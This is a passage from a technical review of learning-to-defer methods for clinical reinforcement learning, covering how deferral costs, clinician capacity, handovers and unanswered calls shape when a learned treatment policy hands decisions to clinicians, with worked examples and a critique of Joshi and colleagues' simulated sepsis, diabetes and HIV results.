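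A smaller c means more deferrals, because more gaps exceed it. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller c in critical care than in chronic care, to be more conservative. But if mistakes in critical care kill more patients, the gaps there are already larger, and lowering c as well may count the same danger twice. A deferral may be less of a burden there because clinicians are close by, but interrupting them may also do more harm because their other patients are just as ill. A better reason for a smaller c is that the estimates may be wrong in ways the model doesn't capture. Where a bad dose can kill within hours, there may be no time to correct it, so a hospital might accept many unnecessary deferrals to avoid missing a few necessary ones.

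### How a fixed capacity sets the price

A ward may know how many calls its clinicians can take even if nobody can put a number on c, the cost of a call. Suppose it has 20 patients and makes a decision for each every four hours, or 120 a day. If the system defers 40 percent of these, the clinicians get 48 calls, which is eight hours of work at ten minutes each. If they have time for only 24, the ward can raise c until only the 24 largest gaps exceed it. If 48 gaps are above 0.5, 36 are above 1 and 24 are above 1.5, the ward would set c to 1.5.

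This figure also helps estimate the value of more staff time. The next few patients in line have gaps just under 1.5, so another hour of clinician time each day, enough for six calls, would gain nearly 9 points. On the AI Clinician's scale, that is about one life saved every three weeks.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove the same result for single predictions. For a fixed model and a limit b on the share of cases that may go to humans, the best rule defers when the human's expected loss is lower than the model's by more than a threshold λ. If G is the difference between the two losses, the right threshold is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

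λb + E[max(G − λ, 0)]

A small increase in λ raises the first term at rate b and lowers the second at a rate equal to the share of cases with G above λ. The minimum is where these rates are equal, so exactly a share b of cases goes to clinicians. If clinicians would do better in fewer than b of the cases, λ is zero because the capacity limit has no effect. A hospital with spare capacity may still want a positive c, since clinicians have other things to do. In general, c should be the larger of a call's own cost and the λ that brings demand down to capacity.

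Zhang and colleagues set the penalty on deferral automatically during training. Their program raises it whenever the human workload exceeds an upper limit, and raises a separate penalty on working alone whenever the workload falls below a lower limit. With limits of 55 and 65 percent, the simulated humans handled about 60 percent of the images.

Any estimate of a system's benefit should also account for limited capacity. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers do this for predictive models. A model's net benefit weighs the good of treating correctly flagged patients against the harm of treating wrongly flagged ones. They recalculate it for a fixed capacity, such as a hospital with only three intensive-care beds available.

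### Charging for later deferrals

Deferring to the clinician at one step of treatment changes how many deferrals come later. Joshi and colleagues' published equations subtract the deferral penalty c only at the current step, so they leave out the penalty for every later deferral. This omission can reverse the decision about whether to defer.

In the earlier example, the risk of instability was 0.4 with the learned policy's dose and 0.1 with the clinician's. A stable patient was worth 10, and the option of calling the clinician later raised an unstable patient's worth to 6. If every call carries a penalty of c = 1.3, the later call's penalty lowers that 6 to 4.7. Deferring now then gains 0.3 × (10 − 4.7) = 1.59, which is more than 1.3, so the system should defer. If the later call's penalty were left out, the gain would be only 0.3 × (10 − 6) = 1.2, and the system would wait.

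If the system defers to the clinician now, this patient will need 1.1 calls on average, one now and a 0.1 chance of another. If it waits, the average is 0.4. Deferring now therefore adds only 0.7 of a call on average, and the cost of 0.91 is less than the gain of 1.2.

To include this cost, the designer changes one line of the Bellman equations:

V_mix(s,t) = V_defer(s,t) − c if g(s,t) = 1

The values now subtract c for every future deferral, and the rule still defers when V_defer − c is greater than V_wait. If the dynamics are known, this rule maximises the expected reward minus c times the expected number of deferrals, so no other rule has a higher expected reward with the same expected number of deferrals or fewer.

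Penalizing later deferrals can also make deferring now less attractive. If clinicians tend to start treatments that the learned policy manages badly, deferring to one now leads to more deferrals later, and a rule that doesn't penalize those will defer too readily.

When clinicians are short of time, ignoring the time that later calls take can put patients in the wrong order. Suppose a second patient has a gap of 1.3, and a call now would not affect that patient's later calls. If later calls are ignored, the second patient ranks ahead of the one in the example, whose gap is 1.2. But a call for the second patient gains 1.3 points per call used, while a call for the first gains 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7.

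The ward calculation above treated the 120 gaps as fixed, which is correct only for one-off decisions. In a sequential problem, raising c removes some later deferrals, which changes the value of later steps and therefore the gaps at earlier ones. It also changes which states patients reach. To find the right c, the ward has to pick a trial value, rerun the backward pass, simulate patients under the resulting mixture policy, count the calls, then adjust c and repeat.

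This search is straightforward if the rule subtracts c for later calls, because raising c then never increases the expected number of calls. If the rule doesn't subtract c for later calls, raising c can increase that number. Suppose that the learned policy's dose leaves 60 percent of patients unstable and the clinician's leaves 10 percent. A stable condition has a value of 10 and an unstable one a value of 2, which a later call raises to 5. At c = 2.8 the later call is worthwhile, so the gap between the two doses is 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 2.5. This is less than c, so the system waits and makes 0.6 calls per patient on average. At c = 3.5 the later call is no longer worthwhile, so the gap is 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 4. This is more than c, so the system calls at once for every patient, and the average rises to 1.

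### When several patients need the clinician at once

Clinicians who can handle 24 calls spread over a day can't handle them all at eight in the morning. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets a separate limit for each expert in each period, and points out that work balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day.

On the example ward, all 20 decisions might fall due at the same time. If four patients need the only clinician for ten minutes each, the last one waits half an hour, and the four waits add up to one hour. If ten patients do, the last one waits an hour and a half, and the waits add up to seven and a half hours. The tenth call does much more harm than the first, so a constant c can't be right for both. Deferrals are likely to cluster like this because a faulty laboratory feed or an unfamiliar infection could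 make the learned policy unreliable for many patients at once.

Saketos and colleagues work out the cost of adding one more question to an expert's queue. It is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from the longer queue:

M_t(b) = c_exp + E[future cost if deferred] − E[future cost if not deferred]

Here b is the number of questions already waiting and c_exp is the cost of one review. The cost of deferring depends on the backlog and the time left, and the model sets it to infinity when the queue is full because the system then can't defer. Each waiting question adds the same cost per round in this model. But a ten-minute delay harms a patient in shock more than a stable one, so a hospital would need a waiting cost that depends on the patient's state, and would need to send the clinician to the most urgent patient first.

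Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, measure the burden of deferring a social media post more simply, by the number of posts of the same type already waiting for review. Their system sends a post to reviewers if the weighted expected loss that review could avoid is greater than that number. They argue that fixed thresholds fail because the flow of posts and the number of reviewers both vary. With a fixed threshold, reviews come too late in busy periods, and in quiet periods the system makes mistakes that reviewers had time to catch.

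A ward could copy this by adding, say, 0.5 to c for each patient already waiting, so that with four waiting the system would require another 2 points of benefit before deferring. This needs no forecast, but it reacts only once a queue has formed. A system that forecast a rush at eight o'clock could call the clinician about some patients at four o'clock. Neither method creates more clinician time, so some patients will still get the learned policy's dose when the clinician's would have been better. A well-chosen c can at best limit this to the patients who lose least.

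### Handing control back and forth

A clinician who takes over has to find out what the system has been doing, so each change of control itself adds work. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues note that drivers likewise face extra mental load whenever a car takes or returns control. If two patterns of control give equal results with equal amounts of human driving, the researchers prefer the one with fewer switches.

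They represent this with a two-layer decision process. In the first layer, the system looks at the current state and at who was in control one step earlier, then chooses who acts now. In the second layer, the chosen driver or program picks an action, and the action determines what happens next. The total cost, which the system tries to minimise, is

Σ_t [road cost + control charge + switching charge]

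with all three terms taken at step t. The road cost depends on the state and the action, the control charge on who is driving, and the switching charge on whether somebody else was driving one step earlier. Because the sum covers every step, it also charges for later human control, which Joshi and colleagues' equations leave out.

Suppose that deferring at three successive steps would gain 2, 0.5 and 2 points, that each deferral costs c = 1, and that each switch costs 0.4. Assume also that none of these decisions affects the others. A rule that ignores switching costs defers only at the first and third steps. Counting the return to the learned policy at the end, this takes four switches, for a net gain of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. Deferring at all three steps takes two switches, for a net gain of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7.

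The threshold for deferring at a given step therefore depends on who controls the steps before and after it. If the clinician controls both, the clinician should also keep the middle step whenever its gap is above 0.2. If the learned policy controls both, a brief handover to the clinician is justified only when the gap exceeds 1.8. The difference between the two thresholds prevents control from passing back and forth over small changes in the patient's readings.

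The two layers also let the system learn how the road behaves separately from how each person drives. In simulations with ten teams, each pairing the same program with a different simulated driver, sharing what the teams learned about the road clearly reduced the losses incurred while learning. Wards could similarly pool data on how patients respond to doses and estimate their own clinicians' habits separately. The switching cost is harder to obtain because ordinary hospital records contain no handovers between a program and a clinician. A hospital would have to choose a figure or measure it once the system is in use.

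### When nobody answers

*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle unanswered deferrals in the care of chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The system would carry out low-risk tasks on its own, such as booking appointments and sending refill reminders. It would send standard increases in medication to a clinician with a recommendation, and go ahead if the clinician did not respond in time. For new drugs, unusual patients and other risky decisions, it would wait for the clinician to decide. The paper does not test this three-way routing, because its simulation doesn't model how clinicians interact with the system.

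If the system goes ahead by default when a call goes unanswered, a deferral only gives the clinician a chance to object. The doses given without review would be those for which the system had estimated that the clinician would do better. If the example ward's system made 48 calls a day and clinicians answered half, patients would receive 24 such doses a day. The mixture policy would no longer be sure to do at least as well as the clinician alone. Calls are also most likely to go unanswered when the ward is busiest, so clinicians would be least likely to review doses when many patients needed them to. A log that counted expired calls as reviews would not show how many doses went unreviewed.

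Whether to make a call that may go unanswered depends partly on what the cost includes. In the earlier example, a gap of 2.4 and a 0.4 chance of an answer gave an expected benefit of 0.96, just short of c = 1. That comparison is right if every call incurs the cost, for example because the alarm itself interrupts people. If the cost is only the time a clinician spends on the case, it applies only when someone answers, and the expected net gain is 0.4 × (2.4 − 1) = 0.56.

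To estimate the chance that a recommendation gets carried out, Singh and colleagues multiply the probability that the organisation can deliver the treatment by the probability that the clinician is willing to start it. They treat an action as unavailable when the result is too low, for instance below 5 percent. A hospital could apply the same method to calls to clinicians. But multiplying the two probabilities assumes they are independent, and a rush of patients would probably lower both.

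Waiting for an answer also has consequences in intensive care, because a norepinephrine infusion keeps running at its last rate until someone decides whether to change it. A change of blood-pressure tablets, by contrast, can usually wait a few days. A sepsis system therefore needs a fallback dose agreed in advance, such as the one in the ward's standing protocol, and a second person to call. If two clinicians each have an independent 0.4 chance of answering, the chance that at least one does is 0.64, and the expected benefit of calling rises from 0.96 to 1.54.

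Going ahead by default is easier to defend when little depends on the clinician's reply. The patient loses an average of 0.02 points through missed replies when the gap is 0.2 and the chance of a reply is 0.9, but 1.44 points when the gap is 2.4 and the chance is 0.4.

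## Other grounds for deferring

The estimates used in the value comparison are least reliable in states with few records, and researchers have proposed other reasons to defer. A system can defer because clinicians rarely gave the treatment it favours, because that treatment's advantage is uncertain, or because equally good policies recommend different treatments. Two further proposals change how the policy is trained and what the clinician sees.

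### Too few records of a treatment

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, fall back on the existing policy wherever the data are thin. They count how often each treatment a occurs in each state s of the records, N(s,a), and choose a threshold N∧. The new policy must then satisfy

π(a|s) = π_0(a|s) if N(s,a) < N∧

The remaining probability goes to whichever well-recorded treatment has the highest estimated value. In their example, four treatments have estimated values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the existing policy chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and fourth have too few records, so they keep their probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2. The third has a higher estimated value than the second, so it gets the remaining 0.7. The fourth has the highest estimate of all, but the new policy can't use it more often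 than before because that estimate comes from too few cases.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is at most ζ below that of the existing policy, where

ζ = [4V_max/(1 − γ)] × √[(2/N∧) log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)] − estimated gain

V_max is the largest possible total reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and treatments, and the estimated gain is the improvement the records seem to show. A higher N∧ shrinks the first term but lets the policy change fewer treatments.

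The formula guarantees almost nothing at the scale of a hospital problem. With the AI Clinician's 750 states, 25 doses, rewards of up to 100 and discount factor of 0.99, and with δ = 0.05, N∧ would have to be about 17 billion to bring the first term down to 10 points. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, likewise found that such bounds are useful only with huge amounts of data. They also showed that a softer version of the method, which limits departures from the existing policy instead of forbidding them, was not provably safe as claimed, and they fixed it.

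Small thresholds do work as a practical safeguard. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for a program crossing a grid of 25 squares. The policies produced by ordinary offline learning beat the existing policy on average, but some were disastrous, even with large data sets, because some moves appeared in the data only once or twice. With thresholds of around 5 to 20, the restricted policies almost always matched or beat the existing policy, even in the worst 1 percent of runs. The exceptions were mainly the smallest data sets with the lowest thresholds.

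The method assumes that the clinicians' policy, π_0, is known and that it produced the records. It doesn't assume that clinicians are good, because it is guaranteed only to do about as well as they do. When π_0 is unknown, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it as the share of cases in each state that received each treatment. The guarantee still holds, with an extra allowance for error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients.

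However, copying clinicians is different from calling one, because the program gives a rare dose to patients at random and a clinician would choose who gets it. Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, therefore include an explicit instruction to defer. Their system considers a treatment only if it meets two conditions:

N(s,a) ≥ N∧ and Q_0(s,a) ≥ V_0(s)

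Here V_0(s) is the estimated value of leaving all treatment decisions to clinicians, and Q_0(s,a) is the estimated value of giving treatment a now and leaving later decisions to clinicians. If no treatment qualifies, the system defers. It can decide which treatments qualify by averaging past outcomes, without first specifying the clinicians' policy.

This approach makes better use of scattered data than methods that penalise every uncertain state. Suppose 100 patients received a dose and then followed such varied courses that most of the later states appear only once or twice. A method that penalises each rare state will reject the dose, although the average outcome of the 100 patients is fairly well known. Sharma and colleagues built a test problem of this kind, and a penalty-based method did poorly on it.

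They also object that Joshi and colleagues' rule has no theoretical guarantee. This objection is fair only when the dynamics have to be estimated. Their own rule has a different weakness, which is that it never defers in a state where every treatment has enough records, even if its choice is barely better than the average. This happens because V_0 is an average over the treatments clinicians gave, so at least one treatment must be at or above it.

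### No convincing advantage over the clinician

A treatment can have plenty of records and still show no clear benefit. Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, let the program depart from clinicians only when a hypothesis test favours the departure. Let a* be the treatment that looks best in state s at step t, and a_0 the one clinicians choose most often. The null hypothesis is that a* is no better:

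H_0: Q(s,a*,t) ≤ Q(s,a_0,t)

Both values assume that the system follows the same cautious policy at later steps. The program samples models of the patient and works backward from the last step, as in Sequential Learning-to-Defer. It chooses a* by majority vote across half of the sampled models, then finds the share of the other half in which a* is no better than a_0. If this share is below a risk level α, the program gives a*. Otherwise, it gives the clinicians' treatment. At α = 0.05, a* must be better than a_0 in more than 95 percent of the models in the second half.

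A treatment can fail this test even if it is better than the clinician's choice. It may look much better on average, but if only a few patients received it, the sampled models will give widely different estimates of its value. The program therefore seldom departs from a guideline that most doctors follow, because the alternatives are rare in the records. A real advantage is easier to establish when practice varies, since each treatment has more records.

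The test is closely related to the sequential value rule. When deferring carries no penalty, α has nearly the same role as Joshi and colleagues' threshold τ. Joshi and colleagues got their best results with τ at 0.2 or 0.4, while Sonabend-W and colleagues tried α at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. These lower values require much stronger evidence before the program may act on its own.

The two methods also represent clinicians differently. One averages over all the doses that clinicians give in a state, while Sonabend-W and colleagues assume a single standard treatment from which doctors sometimes depart at random. If 55 percent of patients in a state received fluid and 45 percent a vasopressor, their test compares a* with fluid alone and treats the vasopressor as noise.

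If the prior and the model are right, α keeps the chance that a departure is no improvement below 5 percent, so the expected number of such cases among 1,000 departures is under 50. Splitting the sampled models in half does not provide an independent check, though, because both halves come from the same patients. A dose that looks good because of a flaw in the records will look good in both halves.

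Sonabend-W and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of a chosen standard. Total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of patients, so the average per patient shrinks as records accumulate. Their standard is the policy the same test would produce if the true model were known, so the bound doesn't establish that the program does at least as well as clinicians.

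Their sepsis experiment used 12,991 stays of ten four-hour blocks, with 1,000 states and 25 doses. The resulting policy differed little from the clinicians' treatment, and most of the methods they compared it with had lower estimated values. They concluded that these data offered no way to improve on clinicians. However, the training records averaged only about four blocks per combination of state and dose, so the test would also have missed many real improvements.

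### Near-optimal policies that disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single choice between two treatments. Its program searches a fixed class of policies, such as all decision trees with three levels of questions. Several trees may do almost equally well over all patients but recommend different treatments for some of them. The program can abstain for those patients.

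1. Split the records in half. On the first half, find the policy with the highest estimated value, and keep every other policy whose estimated value is close enough that the difference could be due to chance.
2. Turn each of these near-optimal policies into one that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best policy. On the second half, choose the abstaining version with the highest estimated value.

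The program estimates a policy's value from the patients who received the treatment the policy recommends, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. This works only if every kind of patient could have received either treatment, and if the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

The second step needs a value for abstaining. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be a patient's outcomes under the two treatments, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sawarni and colleagues credit each abstention with

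[Y(1) + Y(0)]/2 + p

which is the average result of tossing a coin plus a fixed bonus p. With n patients, their bound on the regret relative to the best policy in the class is then of order

[d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)] / (p n κ²)

where d measures how flexible the class is and κ is the smallest probability with which any kind of patient received either treatment. Without the bonus, the bound is of order

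(1/κ) × √{[d log(n/d) + log(1/δ)]/n}

Ignoring the logarithms, 100 times as many patients make the first bound 100 times smaller but the second only 10 times smaller, because it takes a lot of data to tell two nearly equal treatments apart. With a bonus, the program does not need to tell them apart, because abstaining gives a higher reward than either treatment whenever the two differ by less than 2p.

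The faster rate is a weaker result than it appears, because the bonus counts towards the program's score. It also requires a large p when data are limited. With 10,000 patients and κ = 0.1, the first bound is smaller than the second only if p is above roughly 0.1, even if we ignore the terms for the flexibility of the class. If the outcome is survival, each abstention is then scored as a coin toss plus 10 percentage points.

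The credit for abstaining doesn't match what any skilled clinician would achieve. If p = 0.1 and the two treatments save 70 and 60 percent of patients, abstaining counts as saving 75 percent, the average of the two plus 10 points. That is more than a clinician would save by giving everyone the better treatment. If the treatments save 90 and 30 percent, abstaining counts as 70 percent, although any competent clinician would choose the first and save 90. The credit depends on the two treatments and on p, but not on how well the clinician chooses between them, so a rule trained on it can't identify the cases in which a particular clinician does better than the program.

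The bonus is easier to interpret as protection against changes in outcomes after training. Sawarni and colleagues assume that outcomes may shift by up to some average amount and that abstaining means choosing at random. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is then the one that maximises this score with p set to half that amount. A hospital that wanted to guard against an average shift of up to 0.1 would therefore set p to 0.05.

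They also describe a version that replaces every abstention with an existing policy, which in a hospital would be what clinicians already do. It trains policies with several bonuses, combines each with the existing policy, and tests the combinations on records that it did not use for training. It adopts the first combination whose improvement over the existing policy passes a statistical test, and if none passes, it keeps the existing policy. In simulations it adopted a worse policy no more than 5 percent of the time. With 500 or fewer records, a plain search for the best policy followed by the same kind of test did better, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining version improved results more often and by more. This version is more relevant to a hospital than the 1/n bound because it compares the program with what clinicians do. However, it still covers only one decision, and a septic patient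 needs a new one every few hours.

### Training the policy for shared control

*Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) chooses between the human and the machine much as the sequential value rule does, by comparing the expected future cost of letting each one act. But it trains the machine together with the switching rule, so that the machine can specialise in the states where it will keep control.

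Training has two stages. The first uses records of the human acting alone. The machine learns mainly from steps at which it would have been in control, with each step reweighted by how likely the human and machine together would be to reach it. In the second stage, the human and machine share control in the real environment and training continues on the results, so the machine can adapt if people behave differently after a handover.

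Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane road, where the penalty was 2 for hitting grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. In one scenario the simulated human couldn't recognise cars and the machine couldn't recognise grass, and together they did better than either alone. A system with a fixed, previously trained machine and a learned switching rule did about equally well. It did worse only in a scenario where the human briefly overlooked cars just after taking over. Straitouri and colleagues' own machine learned to keep control when a handover would be dangerous.

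Fitting only the switching rule lost little in this experiment unless the handover itself affected the human, which is encouraging for a hospital that may not change its approved policy. Some of the loss in that case might be avoidable, because the switching rule's inputs included the road but not who had just been driving. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues include that information, which would let a rule account for a lapse after a handover without retraining the machine.

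Specialisation also creates a risk that a driving score doesn't measure. A policy trained to handle only some states may perform poorly in the rest, which matters if the clinician doesn't answer a call. An approved policy trained to treat every patient at least has a dose for those states. The second training stage would also mean experimenting on patients.

The theory doesn't guarantee that the jointly trained system beats the human or the machine alone. Straitouri and colleagues derive the training updates and show that some parts converge when the switching rule is held fixed, but they don't prove that the whole method converges. They also assume that the human's choices depend only on the current state. In their experiments, they gave the first training stage the human's true policy, which a hospital would have to estimate.

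### Choosing what the clinician sees

All the methods so far treat a handover as a choice of who decides. The decision may also depend on what that person is given to work with. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose an expert and a source of information together, before anyone has seen the information. For expert j and source k, the expected cost is

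expected loss of expert j with source k + β_j + γ_k

where β_j is the fee for the expert and γ_k the fee for the source. One option is always to provide nothing extra, at no fee. The best rule finds the cheapest source for each expert, then picks the expert whose total is lowest.

Suppose a junior doctor chooses the wrong treatment 30 percent of the time without a heart ultrasound and 12 percent with one, while a consultant is wrong 15 percent of the time without the scan and 14 percent with it. Suppose also that the fees are 0.01 for the junior doctor, 0.05 for the consultant and 0.04 for the scan. If no scan is available, the consultant is the better choice, because the error rate plus fees is 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the junior doctor. With a scan, the total is 0.17 for the junior doctor and 0.23 for the consultant, so the system should order a scan and call the junior doctor.

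Montreuil and colleagues show that training such a rule can favour the wrong expert when the method learns the choice of expert and the choice of source as two separate scores and multiplies their losses. In their example, the first expert's loss is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is best, but training favours the second because the first expert's high loss with advice counts against them, even though nobody would choose that option. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the expected loss of every pair of expert and source and add the known fees afterwards. They prove that as the training loss approaches its minimum, the system's decisions approach the best possible ones.

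They tested the method on fact-checking and payment fraud detection, with language models and other classifiers as the experts. The gains were small. At one level of fees, for example, the average cost on fact-checking was 0.576, compared with 0.584 for the standard method. A researcher can run a classifier on the same case with and without a passage of text, but hospital records don't show what a doctor would have done with an extra scan or a suggested dose.

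The idea could extend to treatment over time by giving V_defer a separate value for each package of information, minus the package's fee. Each value would also need to account for delay, because a patient's state can change while the clinician waits for a scan.

### One patient under four rules

The differences between these grounds are easiest to see in a single case, here with invented numbers. Suppose a septic patient needs one last treatment decision, and survival is the only remaining outcome. The records contain 460 patients in the same state. Clinicians gave fluid to 400, of whom 320 survived, and norepinephrine to 60, of whom 52 survived. If the prior treats all survival rates as equally likely, expected survival is about 80 percent with fluid and 85.5 percent with norepinephrine. The learned policy would give norepinephrine, but another policy with nearly the same estimated value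 over all patients would give this patient fluid.

| Ground for deferring | What the records give | Setting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few records | 60 patients received norepinephrine | At least 50 needed | Give norepinephrine |
| No convincing advantage | 13 percent chance that norepinephrine is no better | Must be below 5 percent | Defer |
| Near-optimal policies disagree | Abstaining counts as about 88 percent survival | p = 0.05 | Defer |
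| Value comparison | Mean gap of about −10 points on the scale from −100 to +100 | Must exceed c = 1 | Give norepinephrine |

The count rule allows norepinephrine because 60 patients received it, which is above the threshold of 50, regardless of their outcomes. If the threshold were 100, the system would defer. The value comparison selects norepinephrine because expected survival is higher than with fluid, which clinicians would usually give. That advantage doesn't have to be certain.

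The hypothesis test uses the same survival estimates but requires much stronger evidence from the learned policy than from the clinician. It defers because a 13 percent chance of no improvement is too high, even though deferring lowers the patient's expected survival. The abstaining program, by contrast, defers because the bonus raises the average of the two survival rates from about 83 percent to 88 percent, above the 85.5 percent for norepinephrine. With p = 0.02, the value for abstaining would be below 85 percent, and the program would give norepinephrine even though the near-optimal policies still disagreed.

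If the estimates are sound, the value comparison gives the best choice for this patient. The argument for the stricter test is that the estimates may be wrong, for instance because the 60 patients who received norepinephrine were less ill in ways the records don't show. But the test protects against this only while data are scarce. With four times as many patients and the same survival rates, the chance that norepinephrine is no better would fall below 1 percent, and norepinephrine would pass the test even if the whole difference in survival came from how ill the patients were before treatment.

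## Tests in simulators and fitted models

A simulator can run the same patient under the learned policy, the clinician's policy and a mixture of the two, whereas a hospital record contains only one course of treatment. Joshi and colleagues tested Sequential Learning-to-Defer on four problems. Two had simulators with known dynamics, and for the other two they fitted a model to HIV records.

### The four test problems

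The first problem is artificial, with eight states, two actions and 15 steps. Every patient starts in state 0 and moves towards state 7. Each step earns 1 point, except in state 6, where it loses 5. In states 2, 3 and 4, one action raises the chance of reaching state 6 and the other lowers it. The two actions swap effects at step 5 and swap back after step 12, and the danger grows between those steps. Joshi and colleagues wrote the learned policy to favour the harmful action in these three states throughout. A good rule should therefore call the expert in states 2, 3 and 4, while each step still earns 1 point.

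The second problem uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The state is one of 13 ranges of blood glucose, and the system chooses among 25 treatment combinations every 15 minutes for a day. During the day, each simulated adolescent gradually turns into another one with different insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption. By the published formula, the change is half complete after about 10 hours and complete after about 21. The policy was learned from patients whose traits stayed fixed. The "clinician" is a second program, which was trained on the drifting patients and sometimes picks a dose at random. It was trained by Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating the value of each action.

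For the two HIV case studies, Joshi and colleagues used the records of 32,960 patients in the EuResist database. The records cover 14 years on average, in blocks of four to six months, and the actions are the 25 most common drug combinations. HIV mutates under treatment and may become resistant to a combination that works now. In case I, the learned policy gives a first-line therapy and the expert policy is a second-line therapy. (The second-line therapy comes from medical guidelines according to the main text, but from clinical collaborators according to the appendix.) In case II, the learned policy gives a first-line therapy typical for HIV subtype C, and the expert policy is the collaborators' choice for patients with subtype M. No clinician treated a patient or responded to a deferral in any of the four tests.

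### What the mixture gained

The table gives the average total reward over 1,000 simulated courses, plus or minus two standard errors, with the deferral rate in brackets. The stationary variant assumes the dynamics never change. The one-step variant bases each decision on the immediate reward alone. The single-model variant draws one model (K = 1) from the posterior instead of 200. The last two rows show versions of the classification methods of Mozannar and Sontag and of Madras and colleagues, which treat each step as a separate decision.

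| Policy | Artificial problem | Diabetes | HIV case I | HIV case II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Learning-to-Defer | 8.03 ± 0.04 (51%) | 36.93 ± 0.17 (40%) | 14.79 ± 0.27 (34%) | 8.75 ± 0.13 (46%) |
| Learned policy alone | −1.80 ± 0.07 | 13.20 ± 0.16 | 5.84 ± 0.17 | 3.29 ± 0.27 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 ± 0.04 | 34.24 ± 0.15 | 14.12 ± 0.59 | 5.63 ± 0.16 |
| Stationary variant | 5.59 ± 0.05 (100%) | 34.33 ± 0.17 (100%) | 11.02 ± 0.23 (63%) | 4.29 ± 0.22 (32%) |
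| One-step variant | 5.58 ± 0.05 (100%) | 36.82 ± 0.23 (41%) | 9.67 ± 0.13 (53%) | 4.59 ± 0.18 (34%) |
| Single-model variant (K = 1) | 8.01 ± 0.03 (51%) | 36.68 ± 0.29 (30%) | 9.31 ± 0.16 (52%) | 6.49 ± 0.39 (37%) |
| Mozannar and Sontag | 6.37 ± 2.23 (47%) | −15.16 ± 0.68 (1%) | 3.82 ± 0.23 (29%) | 4.73 ± 0.30 (42%) |
| Madras and colleagues | 5.73 ± 0.22 (100%) | 35.39 ± 0.48 (33%) | 3.33 ± 0.48 (40%) | 4.97 ± 0.13 (36%) |

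The mixture clearly beat the expert in three of the four tests. The artificial problem gives the clearest evidence that looking ahead helps. With no penalty for deferring, the full method correctly deferred in states 2, 3 and 4, while the one-step variant deferred only in state 6, too late to prevent the harm. Even with its best settings, the one-step variant could do no better than deferring to the expert at every step.

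In the diabetes test, however, the one-step variant did about as well as the full method. Joshi and colleagues explain that the effects of treatment appear quickly, so the immediate reward captures most of them. Allowing for the patient's drift mattered more, since the stationary variant again ended up deferring every time. Mozannar and Sontag's method scored −15, but this is not a fair measure of its deferrals, because the method learns its own doses instead of using the learned policy and deferred only 1 percent of the time.

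In HIV case I, the mixture scored only 0.67 higher than the expert, which is about two standard errors, and the intervals overlap. Joshi and colleagues also reported the best of 66 combinations of the deferral cost c and the threshold τ. If all 66 were equally good, picking the highest score would add roughly 0.3 to it by chance. The stated margins may also be too narrow. In the artificial problem, two variants that always defer, and are therefore the same policy as the expert, scored about 0.1 higher than the expert, more than their margins allow. These problems don't undermine the other three results, where the mixture was ahead by 2.5 to 3.1 points. Joshi and colleagues also plotted value against deferral rate for every setting, and their method gave the best trade-off overall, so its lead doesn't depend on one lucky choice. Even a tie in case I would be useful, because the mixture relied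 on the expert for only a third of the decisions.

The values include no penalty for deferring, which makes the mixture look better than it should against the learned policy alone, but not against the expert alone, who makes every decision. In the diabetes test, the mixture deferred 38 times per patient per day, or about once every 38 minutes, and scored 23.7 points more than the learned policy. A penalty of more than 0.62 points per deferral would make this mixture worse than never deferring. The single-model variant deferred about 28 times and scored 0.25 points less than the mixture, a difference within the margin of error, so even a small penalty could make it the better choice. No hospital could provide a clinician to take over for 15 minutes at a time as often as either version requires.

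### Why a real policy would be a harder test

In all four tests, the learned policy alone scored far below the expert. Joshi and colleagues designed it to fail in the artificial problem, trained it on the wrong kind of patient in the diabetes test, and, in the HIV cases, gave it a therapy that resistance could defeat. A hospital would consider a learned policy only if it seemed at least as good as its clinicians on average. The rule would then have to find the few, possibly rare, states in which the policy does harm. The tests show that the rule can compensate for a bad policy, which is easier.

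The HIV results also depend on a model of how patients respond. Since nobody knows the true dynamics, Joshi and colleagues chose the parameters that make the records most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and simulated every policy in that model. They warn that a biased model may bias the scores. The margins in the table measure only the variation between simulated courses. Simulating a million courses instead of a thousand would make the margins about 30 times narrower without making the model more accurate. The paper describes no separate group of patients for the scoring model, so the same error in the records could both distort the rule and raise its score.

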